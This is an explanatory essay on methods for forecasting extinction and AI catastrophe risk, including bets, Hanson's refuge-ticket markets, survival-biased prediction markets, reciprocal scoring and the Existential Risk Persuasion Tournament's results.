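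A trader who is right about the danger could also lose a bet because of how the contract is worded. The survey asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2030 among both experts and superforecasters. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

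A broader contract avoids some disputes over wording but is harder to interpret. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet on whether the world economy will change dramatically by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will cause such a change but hasn't decided whether it will be good or bad. Like a high interest rate, this bet could reflect either fear of disaster or hope of a boom.

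### Places in a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, Robin Hanson proposed selling tickets to a shelter built to outlast a wide range of disasters, because people could trade the tickets now and they would remain valuable until just before a catastrophe. The shelter he imagined was a mine with years of food and power, where forty hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technical experts and thirty amateurs would live at any one time. A ticket would give an amateur a place for a set period. Speculators who foresaw a disaster could buy tickets early and sell them at a profit as other people became afraid.

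Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. *Compare Refuge, Resort* addresses this by pairing each refuge with a resort that is similarly basic but offers no protection, such as a cheap hotel above the shelter. Hanson's measure of danger is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket.

Suppose a month at the resort costs $1,000. A disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking that month, and the refuge would raise an occupant's chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $500 extra for the refuge, so a refuge ticket would cost 1.5 times as much as a resort ticket. If the chance of disaster doubled, it would cost twice as much as a resort ticket. Because the refuge ticket offers a better chance of survival instead of money, its price includes the value of the buyer's life, which a share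 price leaves out.

The ticket price would reflect only disasters in which the refuge might help. If a hostile AI could find and kill the people inside, a greater risk from that AI would not make the ticket more valuable. Hanson suggests building refuges of different strengths to learn how severe a disaster people expect, but ticket prices for even the strongest refuge could not reflect the risk of a disaster that nobody survives.

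The size of the premium is also hard to interpret, because the highest bidders would probably be rich. A buyer who valued their life at $100 million would pay $5,000 extra for the same protection. Hanson therefore relies on comparisons. For example, he would sell some tickets valid only if a government starts a geoengineering program, and others valid only if it does not.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) why such comparisons can mislead. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so forecasters may expect more deaths under a mask rule even if they think masks save lives. Similarly, governments might start geoengineering only if the climate had become dangerous, so refuge tickets could cost more with geoengineering than without it, even if it made people safer.

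One reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson answered that ticket prices would still be useful if owners had a substantial chance of getting into a refuge, and that comparisons between policies would be distorted only if that chance depended on the policy. But he accepted that ticket sales would not cover the cost of the refuges, so someone would have to subsidize them.

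### Prediction markets on extinction

A prediction market could sell one contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out by a certain date and another that pays $1 if it survives, but only people who bet on survival could collect.

Suppose the survival contract costs 80 cents and a trader thinks extinction has a 30 percent chance. In an ordinary market, the trader would refuse to pay 80 cents for an expected payout of 70 cents. Here, a trader who would otherwise save the money should buy, because they gain 20 cents in every future where they are alive. The owner of an extinction contract can profit only by selling it before extinction, if other people become more afraid and its price rises.

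As in markets on distant presidential elections, betting against an unlikely outcome ties up money, so the price of a bet on extinction need not fall to zero. Traders who can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere will pay at most about 89 cents for a guaranteed dollar in three years. A bet on extinction could therefore keep trading at up to 11 cents even if no trader feared extinction.

Play-money markets listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* once gave a 7 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. A version that the site would cancel in 2027 gave 12 percent. Canceling a market normally returns the stakes, so people who bet on survival in that version could not win simply by waiting. That may explain the higher figure, although play money is weak evidence.

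Paying forecasters for accuracy has the same flaw. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability q of extinction receives 1 − q² dollars if humanity survives and 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it dies out. If she could spend the money either way, she would do best to report what she believes. But she can spend it only if humanity survives, so she should report zero. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to asking someone whether a company will go bankrupt when the company can pay them only if it survives.

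One way around this is to pay for predictions of what other people will think. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people will bet closer to the event, when they presumably know more. These bets can pay while everyone is alive, but they are informative only if the later bettors have some reason to be accurate.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which divides skilled forecasters into two independent teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organizer can pay as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the next century.

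Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can all settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next hundred years, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all do serious research and say 500 million. In either case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the research, and expect careful work to lead to the same answer, they should do the research too.

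Forecasters may also leave out evidence that they think the other team lacks. Larger teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a given article, the team has about a 0.5 percent chance of missing it.

In an experiment on questions whose answers researchers could check, people paid by reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and more accurate than people with no incentive. Lehmann points out that the reciprocal scoring group was predicting the answers of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted more than themselves, so the result may not hold for two groups of equal skill. After reviewing more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, he concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet.

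*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a related idea to markets. Forecasters take turns, each seeing the earlier forecasts, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after every turn. Most forecasters earn more if they moved the market closer to the final forecast, while the last few receive a flat fee. The paper shows mathematically that honesty can be the best strategy if, among other things, everyone starts with the same beliefs and differs only in the information they have received. This assumption fits the debate over AI poorly, since people who have seen much of the same evidence give estimates more than a hundred times apart.

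### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of reciprocal scoring on extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It asked 169 experts and superforecasters for their own forecasts and for predictions of what the others would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction a 6 percent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1 percent. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

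Those who best predicted other people's answers gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction at 0.4 percent, compared with 7 percent for the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments better.

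Another explanation is that people assume others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, anyone with a high estimate who assumed this would predict the group badly, even if they were right about extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most concerned about AI did overestimate how worried the others were. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the lower estimates were more accurate.

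How researchers ask the question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the risk as odds instead of a percentage lowered the typical answer by a factor of about a million. Trained forecasters are probably less affected, but a reader of the institute's announcement argued that nobody had tested how much less.

By September 2025, researchers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. This counts against the superforecasters' judgment of how fast AI would advance, but not necessarily against their view of whether it would kill everyone. Across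 the 38 questions, participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought extinction was.
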